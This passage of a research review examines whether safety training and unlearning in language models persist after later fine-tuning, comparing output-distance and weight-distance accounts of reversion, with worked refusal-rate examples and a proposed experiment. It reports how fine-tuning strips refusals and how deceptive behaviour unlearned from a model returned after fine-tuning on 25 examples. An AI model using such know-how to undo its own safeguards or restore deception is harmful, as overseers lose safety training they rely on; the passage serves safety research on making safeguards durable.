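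The two losses are the model's current loss on the forgotten data and the lowest it could reach. The ratio compares that loss's curvature in its steepest and shallowest directions. A high ratio slows gradient descent because a step small enough for the steep direction makes little progress along the shallow one. However, this is only an upper limit on relearning time, so a high value allows slow relearning but doesn't guarantee it. The limit also assumes a convex loss, which real networks don't have.

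Moving the weights without changing the outputs can help protect privacy. An attacker who has both the original and unlearned models can subtract their weights, and the difference can reveal what the developer removed. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights while nearly preserving the model's predictions on the retain set, to obscure that difference and shrink the gradients on the forgotten data. Adding this to SCRUB lowered an attacker's score for identifying the most memorised forgotten images from 0.71 to 0.61 (guessing gives 0.5), while hardly changing test accuracy.

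Maheri and colleagues did not test relearning. Smaller gradients on the forgotten data might slow relearning at first, but a determined attacker could try other learning rates. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) distinguishes preventing accidental misuse from stopping a motivated attacker. Rescaling might help prevent accidental misuse, since an ordinary customer is unlikely to search for the best learning rate.

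### The conflict with elasticity

The elasticity account seems to predict that models farther from their pretrained distribution revert faster. In rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues found that models with more safety training lost safety faster at first when trained on unsafe answers. They attribute the fast drop to the model being far from its pretrained distribution, and the later slowdown to it having come close. Siddiqui and colleagues, by contrast, found that image classifiers farther from their original weights regained less.

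The two accounts measure different distances. The force in the elasticity account is

$$\text{force}\;\propto\;|D_i|\;\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{D_i}),$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and the second factor is the change in KL divergence between the model's outputs and that dataset. The formula contains no weight distance, so a model could be far from its old outputs but close to its old weights.

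In Lee and colleagues' experiment, output distance could not have predicted which of the two students would relearn Korean faster. Both were about equally far from the bilingual model's old outputs, but the one that started from the bilingual model's weights relearned Korean much faster.

Distance from the old checkpoint doesn't fully explain the rebound results. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and another 55%, both refused 5% before safety training, and each loses half its remaining gain for every hundred unsafe examples. After the first hundred, the first model drops 45 points to 50%, and the second drops 25 points to 30%. The model with more safety training falls faster because it has more to lose, but it stays safer throughout. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models with more safety training ended up less safe than those with less, so something else must have made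 their decline faster or taken it further.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* proposes that narrow, repetitive answers strengthen the rebound, which could be the missing factor. But its full formula also multiplies the rebound force by $\pi^+\pi^-$, the probability of an aligned answer times the probability of a misaligned one. If both kinds of answer always open with the same word, the force is $-0.80$ at 90% refusals and $-0.98$ at 99%. After the multiplication, it contributes $-0.072$ and about $-0.010$ to the change in the refusal rate. In this simplified case, the force is stronger on the model that refuses more often, but that model initially changes about seven times more slowly, so a greater distance in outputs needn't mean a faster return.

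Ji and colleagues varied the amount of safety data, which probably moved both the outputs and the weights, but they didn't report either distance as a predictor of reversion. The accounts are compatible if distance in outputs and distance in weights are treated separately, but for refusals this is still a hypothesis. *RL's Razor* supports measuring distance in outputs when the aim is to preserve what a model can do, but it doesn't show which distance predicts the return of something that training removed.

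### Refusals, honesty and values

No study appears to have tested, across a set of language models, whether distance from the base or pre-intervention checkpoint predicts the later loss of refusals, honesty or values. The evidence that distance predicts reversion comes from work on image labels and factual knowledge, and it is weak for language models even in those areas.

A few studies come close to testing this. LoX pushed a Llama model farther along the main directions of its safety training, and its refusals survived later fine-tuning better. But the method chose the directions as well as the distance, so distance alone may not explain the result, and the paper didn't test whether distance predicted how well refusals survived across different models. Bach and colleagues measured KL divergence from the pretrained model after harmless fine-tuning had weakened refusals. This measures the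 result of reversion, so it can't show whether the models that began closest to their pretrained versions were the most likely to revert.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) studies how fine-tuning moves a model's activations on harmful prompts away from the directions that support refusals in the aligned model. Tracking this shift might give early warning that a model is losing its refusals, but the shift is measured from the aligned checkpoint, not the base model.

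*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained models to stop deceiving and then tried to restore the deception by fine-tuning. In one test, the model gave deceptive answers 2% to 3% of the time after fine-tuning on ten examples, but 88% of the time after 25. The examples demonstrated deception, so the fine-tuning at least partly taught it anew. The paper didn't relate the return of deception to the model's distance from an earlier checkpoint.

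The results on factual knowledge may not carry over to refusals. Weights that matter for facts about a pathogen may be almost inactive during later training on tax questions, so an edit to them could last. But a refusal depends partly on how the model begins its answer, and nearly every example in ordinary fine-tuning changes how the model begins answers. If the output-routing account is right, few of the weights behind refusals would be inactive during later training, and moving them farther from the old checkpoint might not prevent reversion.

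Researchers could test this directly by training several models from one base checkpoint to the same refusal rate and general ability, using methods that leave them at different distances from that checkpoint in weights and outputs. They would record both distances, fine-tune every model on the same harmless data and compare how many refusals each one lost. They could also include a copy of one model with its units shuffled, which would be far from the checkpoint in weights but should lose its refusals just as quickly as the original.
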